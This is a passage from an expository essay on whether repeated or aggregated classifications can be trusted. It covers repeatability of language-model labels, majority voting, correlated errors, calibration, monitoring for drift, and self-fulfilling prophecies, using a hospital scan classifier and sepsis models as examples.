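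The model withheld far more answers than its rule required. Of the withheld answers, 91.2% were correct. At most 22% of them can have had a 60% or lower chance of being correct, because a larger share would have pulled the average below 91.2% even if all the others were certain to be correct. The model ranked its answers well but applied a much stricter threshold than 60%. In a hospital, a classifier with such a strict threshold would send specialists thousands of scans that it had already labelled correctly.

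### Whether a signal can reach the single case

Virani and colleagues object to relying on a classifier's overall accuracy because it can't show whether a particular prediction is reliable. Their method faces a similar objection. A user should trust "I know" only if outputs with that verdict are usually correct, and the user can find that out only by counting over many outputs. A probe likewise needs labelled answers, and a confidence of 0.9 means little until someone has checked how often outputs with that confidence are right. The signals give the radiologist a narrower class than "all flags", such as flags with a high score and no disagreement among five models, but they don't provide a success rate for this flag alone.

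A defender can reply that a probability for one case needn't come from counting similar cases. Dawid's card player knows his chance of winning from the make-up of the deck, and Kumaran and colleagues use a theory from neuroscience that works similarly. Suppose an image favours one answer with strength +1 or the other with strength −1, equally often. The observer's internal evidence *d* is that strength plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule then gives log-odds of 2*d* in favour of the first answer, without using any record of past answers. If *d* is 1.5 on this occasion, the first answer has a 95% chance of being right, and if *d* is 0.2, about 60%.

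This is a good reply to the complaint that any choice of reference class is arbitrary, because the evidence that produced the answer determines which cases belong together. But there is still a reference class, since every image with the same *d* gets the same probability. The calculation also depends on assumptions about the noise and the mix of images, which someone has to check over many trials. The experiments are evidence that the logit gap rises and falls with *d*, but they don't establish that it gives the right probability without calibration.

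The calculation also cannot be done for most real tasks. When Kumaran and colleagues asked models to count or find objects in blurred scenes, the gap still helped to predict which answers were right, but wrong answers no longer showed the pattern the theory predicts. Nobody knew how the evidence in such a scene turns into an answer, so they could not tell whether the theory had failed or did not apply. Reading a radiology scan is more like these tasks than like comparing two patches of different contrast.

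She may also get conflicting signals. A flag could have a softmax score of 0.95 even though five other models' scores range from 0.3 to 0.99 and no training scan lies nearby. The hospital can train another classifier to predict from these signals whether a flag is correct, but this requires labelled flags, and the hospital may have only a handful with this combination of signals.

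## Classifying the same item more than once

The hospital can learn more about a flag without labelling any new scans, by submitting the same scan again and checking whether the label changes. A classifier's repeatability is how often it gives the same item the same label, whether or not that label is correct. Running a purpose-built classifier again usually reveals nothing, but an unchanged prompted language model can give the same scan a different label.

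### Why a label can change

The most familiar cause is sampling. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a language model picks each token by a weighted random draw. If "abnormal" has a probability of 0.9 and "normal" has 0.1, one run in ten will produce "normal". A setting called temperature divides the logits before the draw, as temperature scaling does, so a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "abnormal" from 0.9 to about 0.99. At a temperature of zero the model always takes the most likely token, so in theory every run should give the same label.

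In practice some labels still change, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of the additions affects the result. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch determines that order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that the same batch can give the same result every time, but a user can't control which batch her request is in.

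Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's top token at each step when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token differed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), but never between two runs of the text alone. In all 62 cases, the logits of the top two tokens were less than 0.05 apart. For a classifier with two labels, a gap that small means a score between about 0.49 and 0.51, so batching by itself should rarely change a label that the model gives directly.

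The risk is greater if the model reasons before answering, because one changed token can change everything after it. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a model write out answers to mathematics problems, 53.8% of the texts differed somewhere between the two conditions, though not necessarily in the final answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

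Rewording the prompt can also change a label. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that prompts with the same meaning produced different labels, especially on interpretive tasks, and that a majority vote only partly stabilized the labels.

### How often labels change

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They used 12 task designs, which varied whether the model judged both categories in one request, whether it saw tweets singly or in groups of six, and whether it had to state its confidence. They ran each combination of model and design three times at a temperature of 1. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if labels agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree.

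The median kappa was 0.91 between runs of the same model and design, 0.76 between designs, and 0.54 between a model and the majority of human annotators. If 30% of tweets receive a label, these values correspond to agreement on roughly 96%, 90% and 81% of tweets. The last figure doesn't measure accuracy, because the human majority isn't necessarily right about what counts as offensive. But a researcher who only repeated one design would have seen the 0.91 and could easily have overestimated how reliable the labels were. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design.

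Other studies also find more agreement between runs of the same model than between different models. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026) used a similar measure called alpha. Average agreement between runs of one model was 0.76 to 0.92, and agreement between models was 0.66 to 0.72. *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026) found the same pattern with five models.

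*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) takes agreement among five runs as evidence that repeated runs can yield "stable and reliable labels". The agreement shows that the labels are stable, but not that they are correct.

### What a majority vote can correct

Suppose three classifiers each choose between two labels and are right 80% of the time. The first has an 80% chance of being right on every item, independently on each run. The second always gets the same 80% of items right and the same 20% wrong. The third is always right on two thirds of the items, and on the rest it has a 40% chance of being right on each run.

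| | Independent errors | Fixed errors | Mostly wrong on hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run is wrong | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Majority of three runs is wrong | 10.4% | 20% | 21.6% |
| Majority of very many runs is wrong | 0% | 20% | 33.3% |
| All three runs agree | 52% | 100% | 76% |
| Label is correct when all three agree | 98.5% | 80% | 90.5% |

With independent errors, the majority of three runs is wrong 10.4% of the time, which is the chance that exactly two runs are wrong (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096) plus the chance that all three are (0.2³ = 0.008). With fixed errors, the runs agree perfectly, but voting doesn't change the error rate. Voting makes the third classifier less accurate, because its 40% chance of a correct label on the hard items falls towards zero as more runs are added.

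Voting helps on an item only if the classifier is more likely than not to label that item correctly. The runs alone don't show whether it is. If 60% of runs label a scan "abnormal", the chance that any one run is correct is 60% if the scan is abnormal and 40% if it is normal.

Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement, since two different labels for one item can't both be right. If two runs disagree on a share *d* of items, their average error rate is at least *d*/2. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), three language models each labelled the items three times and gave the same label every time for 81.1% to 89.1% of them, depending on the model. For each remaining item, at least one of the three labels was wrong, assuming that each item has one correct label. The lower bounds on the models' error rates therefore range from 3.6% to 6.3%. Perfect agreement would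 have reduced the lower bound to zero without setting an upper bound.

Real language models can be close to the classifier with fixed errors. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) asked GPT-4.1 each question up to 20 times. On MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions, the error rate was 21.2% for a single answer and 20.0% for the most common of 20 answers. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every question, the most common answer would have been wrong less than 1% of the time. Taking the most common answer helped somewhat more on school mathematics, where it reduced the error rate from 6.4% to 4.6%.

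### Agreement as a confidence score

Even if voting doesn't change the label, the share of runs that produce the most common label can serve as a confidence score, known as self-consistency. If eight of ten runs flag a scan, the score is 0.8. For a model that answers with only the label at a temperature of 1, this share estimates the probability of the label's token, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for ten runs. A developer who can read that probability directly gains nothing by repeating the question. Repetition is more useful when the provider hides the token probabilities, or when the model reasons before answering and may reason differently each time.

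Self-consistency needs calibration like any other score. The classifier with fixed errors would have a self-consistency of 1 for every output, even though a fifth of those outputs would be wrong. Stated confidence may have a similar weakness. Reiter and colleagues found that it tracked agreement with the model's own repeated labels more closely than agreement with people.

Mouzouni combines self-consistency with conformal prediction to produce a guarantee for any system that accepts repeated questions:

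1. Ask each of *n* calibration questions several times, typically ten.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing and rank them by frequency.
3. Have a person check whether the most frequent answer is right.
4. Divide the number of questions on which it is right by *n* + 1.

The result, called the "reliability level", was 94.6% for GPT-4.1 on school mathematics, which corresponds to 474 correct answers out of 500. If a user wants higher coverage than this, the method returns a set of two or more of the most frequent answers. The size of the set depends on the rank of the correct answer in the calibration questions.

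This guarantee applies to the system's performance on a type of task, not to a single query. According to the paper's list of limitations, coverage is marginal, meaning that it is an average over questions and may be lower for individual difficult ones, though one passage calls the guarantee per-query. A question on which all ten runs agreed got the same reliability level, 94.6%, as one on which only four agreed. That figure is close to the accuracy of the majority answer and does not reflect how many runs agreed, which might have distinguished the two questions.

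Mouzouni also says that the reliability level differs from the success rate on new questions by at most 1/(*n* + 1) for *n* calibration questions, or 0.2 percentage points for 500, but this limit holds only on average over many possible calibration sets. On MMLU, the reliability level was 83.4%, but the majority answer was right on only 79.8% of the test questions. Ordinary sampling error could explain the difference, and that error would be larger with the 50 to 100 checks that Mouzouni suggests. If the true success rate is 80%, a rate measured from 50 checks has a standard deviation of nearly six percentage points.

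### Consistency, calibration and discrimination

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure repeatability separately from the quality of confidence scores. They tested AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Over five attempts, an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times.

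They also asked each agent how confident it was after finishing a task. They used the answers to compute the expected calibration error and the AUROC, which measures discrimination. An agent could do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, an agent that always succeeded at the same 80% of tasks and always reported a confidence of 0.8 would be perfectly consistent and calibrated, but its confidence would not distinguish the tasks it had failed from the ones it had completed successfully.

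The researchers ran 15 models, released between 2024 and 2026, five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks (GAIA) and 26 customer service tasks (τ-bench). They set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Outcome consistency was low across the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer service tasks but not on the assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

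These rates probably don't carry over to labelling, because a single short answer gives runs fewer chances to diverge. But calibration and stability are separate for a classifier too, so if a new version has better-calibrated scores, the hospital can't infer that the labels have become more stable.

### Voting across different models

If one model repeats its own mistakes, the hospital could poll several. This works best when the models fail on different items, but they often fail together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options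 per question, two wrong models chose the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% expected by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A developer who picks the few most accurate models for a panel may therefore get less variety than they would expect from models with different names.

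Using a second model to check the first has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it makes the same mistake.

When there are only two labels, two models that are both wrong about an item give it the same label, so the accuracy of a majority vote among three models depends on how often at least two are wrong on the same item. Suppose each model errs on 20% of scans, and each pair errs together on 12%, including the 10% on which all three err. The majority is then wrong on 16% of scans, compared with 10.4% if the errors were independent.

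Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested majority voting among 15 models on 305 questions with four options each. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help.

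That conclusion is too strong. The 15 models averaged about 74.6%, so the vote was nearly ten points above that average, and it beat 11 of the 15. It lost to the best model, but a user needs labelled questions to find out which model that is. Shared errors limited the gain, since 15 independent models with the same average accuracy would have reached about 98% by majority vote.

They also report that for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, and infer that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

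### Many outputs from one classifier

A classifier can also make the same error on many items. Suppose a portable scanner leaves a mark in the corner of every image and the classifier mistakes it for a tumour. Five hundred flags from that scanner all come from this one mistake, though they may look like separate findings.

When specialists check a random sample of outputs, each check is separate evidence about the classifier's accuracy, and the usual margins of error apply. Unchecked outputs don't provide such evidence. In the first example, the classifier flagged 1,350 of 10,000 scans, although only 1,000 were abnormal. If the hospital treated each flag as an independent report of an abnormality, it would estimate that 13.5% of scans are abnormal, with a margin of error of 0.7 points, when the true figure is 10%. Running the classifier on a million similar scans would shrink the margin,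 but the estimate would stay near 13.5%.

Reiter and colleagues estimated how large this kind of error can be. The table shows the margin of error for the share of their 3,000 tweets that contain offensive language, as they add each source of variation:

| Sources of variation included | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Choice of tweets | ±1.5 points |
| Also repeated runs | ±1.6 points |
| Also task design | ±11.1 points |
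| Also choice of model | ±12.8 points |

Together, these sources make the variance 76.7 times as large as it would be from the choice of tweets alone. The 3,000 labels are therefore about as informative as 39 would be if the choice of tweets were the only source of variance. Differences between repeated runs add almost nothing to the margin of error, so a researcher can't discover the problem by running the same model and prompt again.

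A few independent checks can be more useful than thousands of further outputs. If specialists read 400 randomly chosen scans, they would probably find close to 10% abnormal. Their margin of error would be about three percentage points, much wider than the classifier's 0.7, but their estimate would be centred on the right figure.

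## Drift and the effects of acting on the outputs

Specialists who read 400 random scans learn how many were abnormal in the period those scans came from. A year later the hospital may have different patients and a new scanner, and its earlier success rates and recalibration maps may no longer be right. Researchers call such changes drift. The hospital also causes some changes by acting on predictions, which can alter what happens to patients and what the hospital learns about them.

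### What can change

Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, define three kinds of change in the data. Here *X* is the scan and *Y* is its true label:

| Kind of drift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Which scans come in, P(*X*) | The chance that a given scan is abnormal, P(*Y* given *X*) | The hospital starts to serve younger patients |
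| Label shift | The base rate, P(*Y*) | What abnormal and normal scans look like, P(*X* given *Y*) | An outbreak makes a lung disease more common |
| Concept shift | The chance that a given scan is abnormal, P(*Y* given *X*) | Which scans come in, P(*X*) | New guidelines count smaller spots as abnormal |

Real changes often mix these kinds. A new scanner, for example, may arrive together with a new group of patients.

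Scores can lose their calibration even if every scan keeps the same chance of being abnormal. The label forecaster's 0.667 matched the share of correct flags only because two thirds of the flags came from scanner A. If the hospital starts using scanner B more, so that each scanner produces half of the flags, only 56.7% will be correct. Classifiers with a large grouping loss are more exposed to this, because their calibration depends on the mix of scans behind each score.

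A hospital that rents a language model also faces the risk that the provider may change the model without saying so. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions several months apart and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. They take this as evidence of drift, but a language model can also change its answer between two runs on the same day, so the figure is hard to interpret without a same-day comparison. The hospital can make that comparison itself by storing a few hundred scans, running them twice on one day to see how many labels change, and running them again each month. The stored scans stay the same, so if many more labels change between months than within a day, the model or its settings must have changed.

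### Correcting for a new base rate

Suppose the share of abnormal scans falls from 10% to 5%, while sensitivity stays at 90% and specificity at 95%. The share of flags that are correct then falls from 66.7% to 48.6%. But accuracy rises from 94.5% to 94.75%, because the classifier is slightly more accurate on normal scans and there are now more of them, so a manager who watches only accuracy would think the classifier had improved a little.

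If the hospital knows the new base rate, it can correct every score with one multiplication. The odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate).

The odds of the base rate fall from 1/9 to 1/19, so the hospital multiplies the odds of each score by 9/19. A score of 0.667 has odds of 2, which become 0.947, or a probability of 0.486. On the log-odds scale, the correction is a Platt map with slope 1 and shift −0.75.

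The hospital can even estimate the new base rate without any new labels. Flags come from abnormal scans at a rate of 90% and from normal scans at a rate of 5%, so

base rate = (share of scans flagged − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05).

After the change, the classifier flags 9.25% of scans, which gives an estimated base rate of 5%. The standard error of this estimate is about 1.1 percentage points with 1,000 scans and about 0.3 with 10,000. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, cite Saerens and colleagues (2002) and Lipton and colleagues (2018) for corrections based on an estimated base rate.

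The correction works only for label shift. Suppose the base rate falls to 5%, but a new scanner also lowers specificity from 95% to 90%. The classifier now flags 14% of scans, and the formula gives a base rate of 10.6%. The hospital would conclude that 68% of flags are correct, when the true figure is 32%.

Abnormal scans can also change in appearance. If an earlier screening programme removes the large, obvious tumours, the remaining ones will be harder to see. With a base rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 70%, the classifier flags 8.25% of scans. The hospital would estimate that 0.4% of clearances are wrong, but the true figure is 1.6%.

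### How calibration holds up over the years

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues published a benchmark of how well models' uncertainty estimates hold up when the data change. Rahman and Tabassum, who cite that work, followed a classifier that predicts which borrowers will default. They used about 1.35 million loans, trained the classifier on those issued before 2010, and tested it separately on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. They compared several policies for updating it, with these three as baselines:

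| Policy | Average calibration error (ECE) | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.035 | 0.608 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.026 | 0.608 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.025 | 0.661 |

Yearly recalibration removed about a quarter of the calibration error. Retraining removed only slightly more, but it also improved discrimination, which recalibration can't do.

These averages don't show how fast calibration decays, because the classifier may already have been poorly calibrated in 2010. With yearly recalibration, calibration and discrimination measured together varied more from year to year than with no updates (0.042 against 0.032), probably because each new map reflected the peculiarities of a single year. However, the uncertainty ranges for the two figures overlap, as there are only nine years of data. The test also favored the two updating policies, since it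 assumed that a lender already knows how last year's loans turned out, when a borrower can default years after taking out a loan.

Medical studies give clearer evidence of decay. Guan and colleagues describe one that followed seven models for predicting acute kidney injury over nine years. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their calibration got worse because the rate of kidney injury and its relation to the predictors changed. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed this. Another study tracked four models that predict death in hospital, using 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. The models could remain useful for more than a year after training, but then needed retraining as their performance gradually declined.

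### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals have used a model from the electronic health records company Epic to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that Wong and colleagues tested the model on patients from outside its development data and found poor calibration, an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33%, and a precision of 12%, all worse than earlier reports had suggested. At those rates, for every 100 patients with sepsis, the model flags 33 and raises about 240 false alarms.

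Other hospitals got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. Part of such a range may come from how evaluators count the scores, because the model scores each patient repeatedly during a stay and an evaluator can count every score or only the patient's highest one.

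Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Precision was still low, staff received many alerts, and results varied widely between institutions. The study advises each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

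These tests compare different places rather than different years, so they aren't direct evidence of drift. But a hospital that adopts a model faces the same difficulty whether the place or the time has changed, because the published figures were measured on other patients.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A hospital has to keep checking for drift, and repeated checks produce false alarms. Suppose an analyst tests every day whether that day's scores still match the outcomes, and raises an alarm whenever a mismatch that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Even if nothing has changed, she has a better than even chance of at least one false alarm within 14 days, and can expect about 18 in a year. She could use a much stricter daily threshold, such as 5% divided by 365, but she would then have to decide in advance how long to monitor, and each day's test would miss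 most real changes.

Separate daily tests also waste information. Ten slightly bad days in a row may be strong evidence of drift even if none of them would raise an alarm by itself. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up such evidence. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, adapt it to calibration:

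1. Choose a change worth detecting, for example that the true odds are half of what the scores imply.
2. When the truth about an item arrives, compute how probable it was if that change has happened, and how probable it was if the scores are still right. Take the logarithm of the ratio.
3. Add this number to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum crosses a limit.

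For a flag with a score of 0.667, halving the odds gives a probability of 0.5. If the scan turns out to be abnormal, the analyst adds log(0.5/0.667), or −0.29, and if it is normal, she adds log(0.5/0.333), or 0.41. Six flags might look like this:

| Flag | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | abnormal | normal | normal | abnormal | normal | normal |
| Added | −0.29 | +0.41 | +0.41 | −0.29 | +0.41 | +0.41 |
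| Sum | 0 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 1.33 |

While two thirds of flags are correct, the sum tends to drift back to zero. Once only 48.6% are correct, it tends to rise.

To set the limit, Franck and colleagues simulate thousands of charts for the same scores, with outcomes drawn as if the scores were right. At each step, they choose the limit so that only a small share of the simulated charts would cross it. With a share of 0.5%, a chart should raise a false alarm about once in 200 steps, and in their simulations the average was once every 205 to 234 steps. When they doubled or halved the odds, or stretched or compressed the log-odds by a factor of two, the chart raised an alarm after 14 to 43 steps on average, depending on the type of change and the number of outcomes per step.

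They also tested the chart on a network trained to tell vehicles from animals without any images of birds or aeroplanes. The chart raised no alarm during 3,500 images of familiar kinds. Birds and aeroplanes then began to make up half of the images, and the chart raised an alarm 32 images later. This was a very large and sudden change, and Franck and colleagues expect a longer delay if new kinds of object appear only now and then. They ran four charts on these images, each designed for a different kind of miscalibration, and two of them missed the change. An analyst who doesn't know what kind of drift to expect should therefore run several charts, but each one adds false alarms.

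### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm, although the analyst can choose how often. Anytime-valid tests, which treat monitoring as a series of bets, limit the chance of ever raising one.

Suppose the analyst starts with a stake of 1. Each time she learns whether a flag was correct, she multiplies the stake by 0.75 if the scan is abnormal and by 1.5 if it is normal. These are the CUSUM chart's ratios without the logarithm. If two thirds of flags are still correct, the bet is fair, because 0.667 × 0.75 + 0.333 × 1.5 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 5%. If she raises an alarm at 20, this limit on the chance of a false alarm holds even if she checks after every flag for as long as she likes.

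If she starts betting when the base rate falls to 5%, the stake typically grows by about 7% per flag and reaches 20 after about 44 flags, or 475 scans. If she started 100 flags before the change, the stake would typically have shrunk to about 0.003 by then, and she would need far longer to reach 20. The CUSUM chart avoids this problem by returning to zero, which is also why it can't offer the same guarantee.

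Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, solves the problem by dividing the stake among all possible starting points. Half of it starts with the first outcome, a sixth with the second, a twelfth with the third, and so on, with the shares adding up to 1. Farran's monitor also doesn't require anyone to specify the expected change in advance. It computes where each outcome falls in the range the model predicted and ranks that position among all the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. If some ranks start to come up more often than others, the monitor bets on those.

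The monitor looks for changes in calibration, not for bad calibration, so it raises no alarm about a model that was always overconfident, and it may raise one if calibration improves. Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 outcomes before a change and 2,500 after. The table shows the average number of outcomes between the change and the alarm, next to the figures for ADWIN, an older method that compares earlier and later data:

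| Type of change | Farran's monitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 | 27 |
| Sudden, starting in some inputs and spreading | 1,919 | 115 |

Farran's monitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in all the others. ADWIN detected changes faster and had fewer false alarms (0.9%), so the guarantee of Farran's monitor brought no practical advantage on these streams. The guarantee would help over longer periods, because ADWIN limits false alarms only within one stretch of data, and they can accumulate over time. Several other methods raised a false alarm in about 90% of the streams or more. The data were artificial and the model predicted numbers instead of labels, so detection delays in a hospital may differ.

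### Monitoring with few labels

All these methods need a true label for each item they use. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of true labels needed by using a second model to label the rest. Suppose the second model's labels imply that the classifier is wrong on 8% of the scans without true labels. On a small sample with true labels, the second model's labels imply an error rate of 5%, but the true rate is 7%. The second model's labels therefore understate the error rate by two percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 10%. This correction removes the bias on average even if the second model is inaccurate, though an inaccurate model makes the estimate less precise.

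The monitor raises an alarm when it can be concluded with high confidence that the average error rate since the start has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. In the tests, it received one labelled item and 15 unlabelled ones at every step. When images became increasingly noisy, the error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and a version that used only the labelled items at about step 800, while a method that used no labels never raised one. In a test with a language model that answered questions, the error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the version that used only labelled items did so at about step 530.

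The guessed labels thus shortened delays of 200 or more steps by only 30 or 40 steps, and the monitor's settings allowed a false alarm in up to a quarter of cases. Averaging from the start can also hide a late rise in errors. If a classifier has an error rate of 5% for 1,000 steps and then 15%, the average takes another 250 steps to reach 7%, even if every error is known.

Some drift can be detected without labels. When the base rate falls from 10% to 5%, the share of scans that the classifier flags falls from 13.5% to 9.25%, which the hospital could notice within about 1,000 scans. It would not know the reason, because a drop in sensitivity could have the same effect. But if new guidelines count smaller spots as abnormal, the scans and scores stay the same, so the hospital can't detect the change from them, however much data it collects.

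### Can a monitor notice drift in a small group?

Suppose the odds of being correct halve for the twenty flags per 10,000 scans that come from patients under thirty on the portable scanner, so that 43% of them are correct instead of 60%. This adds between three and four errors per 10,000 scans and lowers the overall share of correct flags from 66.7% to 66.4%. A monitor that tracks all flags together would almost certainly not detect the change.

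Farran found the same problem. When the change began in one part of the inputs and spread, the average delay before the alarm was 25 times as long as for a sudden change across all inputs. The alarm usually came only after the drift had spread, which was too late for the people affected first.

The hospital can give each group its own monitor. With forty groups and a total false-alarm chance of 5%, each stake would have to reach 800 instead of 20. Because stakes grow by multiplication, the analyst would need only a little over twice as many flags from a group, about 98 instead of 44 at the growth rate in the earlier example. At twenty flags per 10,000 scans, 98 flags would take about 49,000 scans from that group.

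### When only flagged scans get a label

A hospital may follow up flagged scans with a biopsy and send the other patients home. It learns that 900 of 1,350 flags were correct, but not that the classifier missed 100 abnormalities. Suppose the classifier gets worse and misses 300, while the number of false flags stays at 450. The share of correct flags falls only from 66.7% to 60.9%, because the extra misses are among scans that nobody checks. A classifier retrained on the hospital's labels can't learn from those misses.

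The remedy is to have specialists check a random sample of cleared scans. In a sample of 400, they would find about five abnormalities before the change and about 14 after it. To estimate sensitivity, the hospital has to weight these checks. If it checks one cleared scan in twenty, each abnormality found in the sample represents about twenty among all cleared scans.

People also adapt to a classifier. Spammers reword their emails until the filter lets them through, so the filter's past success rate overstates how well it will catch the reworded emails. A specialist who sees a classifier's flag before reading a scan may lean towards agreeing with it. If her reading serves as the true label, the classifier will look more accurate than it is. A hospital can avoid this by hiding the flag from the specialists who check the classifier's outputs.

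### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Doctors use a sepsis model to prevent the outcome it predicts, whereas a tumour on a scan is there whether or not a classifier flags it. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of sepsis, the model scores them 0.4, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. Only 20 patients develop sepsis, so the score looks twice as high as it should be, although it was right about the risk without the warning. If the hospital recalibrates the score to 0.2 and doctors treat only patients above 0.3, they will stop treating this group, and 40 in 100 will develop sepsis again.

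Treatment prompted by a model's warnings can lower the model's measured sensitivity, which complicates the results for Epic's sepsis model. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without treatment, a model flags 60 of them, and treatment prevents sepsis in 40 of those 60. An evaluator will count the 60 remaining cases, of which the model flagged 20, and report a sensitivity of 33% instead of 60%. Warnings would have to prevent two thirds of flagged cases to have an effect this large, so this probably doesn't explain most of Wong and colleagues' result, but the sensitivity figure alone isn't enough to rule it out.

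Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* imagines a hospital that offers a scarce form of life support only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. Patients who have had a stem-cell transplant fall below that threshold, so they don't receive the life support, and more of them die. If the technology later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that acting on a prediction can prevent doctors from learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. If they withhold treatment because of the prediction from a patient who would have died anyway, her death can't show whether treatment would have helped.

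### Good discrimination can hide harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model's discrimination can improve while its use harms patients. In the paper's example, a medical centre wants to give fewer cancer patients radiotherapy near the end of life. It uses a model to predict who will survive six months, and treats only those with good prospects. The centre therefore withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, who have worse prospects but would benefit more from it.

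Suppose half of the patients have fast-growing tumours, and radiotherapy helps only them:

| | Model's score | Survival when everyone was treated | Survival with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 0.6 | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing tumour | 0.4 | 40% | 20% |

Survival in the second group halves, but the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups are now easier to tell apart. Conversely, if doctors use a model to find high-risk patients and treat them successfully, those patients' outcomes become more like other patients' and the AUROC falls. A hospital that judged both models by their AUROC would keep the harmful one instead of the useful one.

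A calibration check would have revealed a change in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that was calibrated before doctors used it stays calibrated afterwards only if, for every kind of patient, either the treatment didn't change or the change made no difference to the outcome. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after is useless for treatment decisions.

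The proof covers a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a treatment that doctors previously gave to everyone or to no one. In a more complex setting, a model could stay calibrated even though using it harms patients. Suppose 100 patients have a score of 0.4, and a new treatment lowers the risk to 0.2 for 50 and raises it to 0.6 for the other 50. Forty will still have the predicted event, so the score remains calibrated, although 50 patients are worse off. Even in the simple setting, a treatment that has no effect on the predicted outcome can have harmful side effects, which calibration doesn't measure.

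Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps by giving some randomly chosen caregivers access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction gives weaker evidence, because other things may have changed at the same time. The hospital could also use such a trial to check the model's scores, by computing them for patients in the group without access, showing them to nobody, and comparing them with outcomes that the model did not influence.

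## When trust in repeated classifications is warranted

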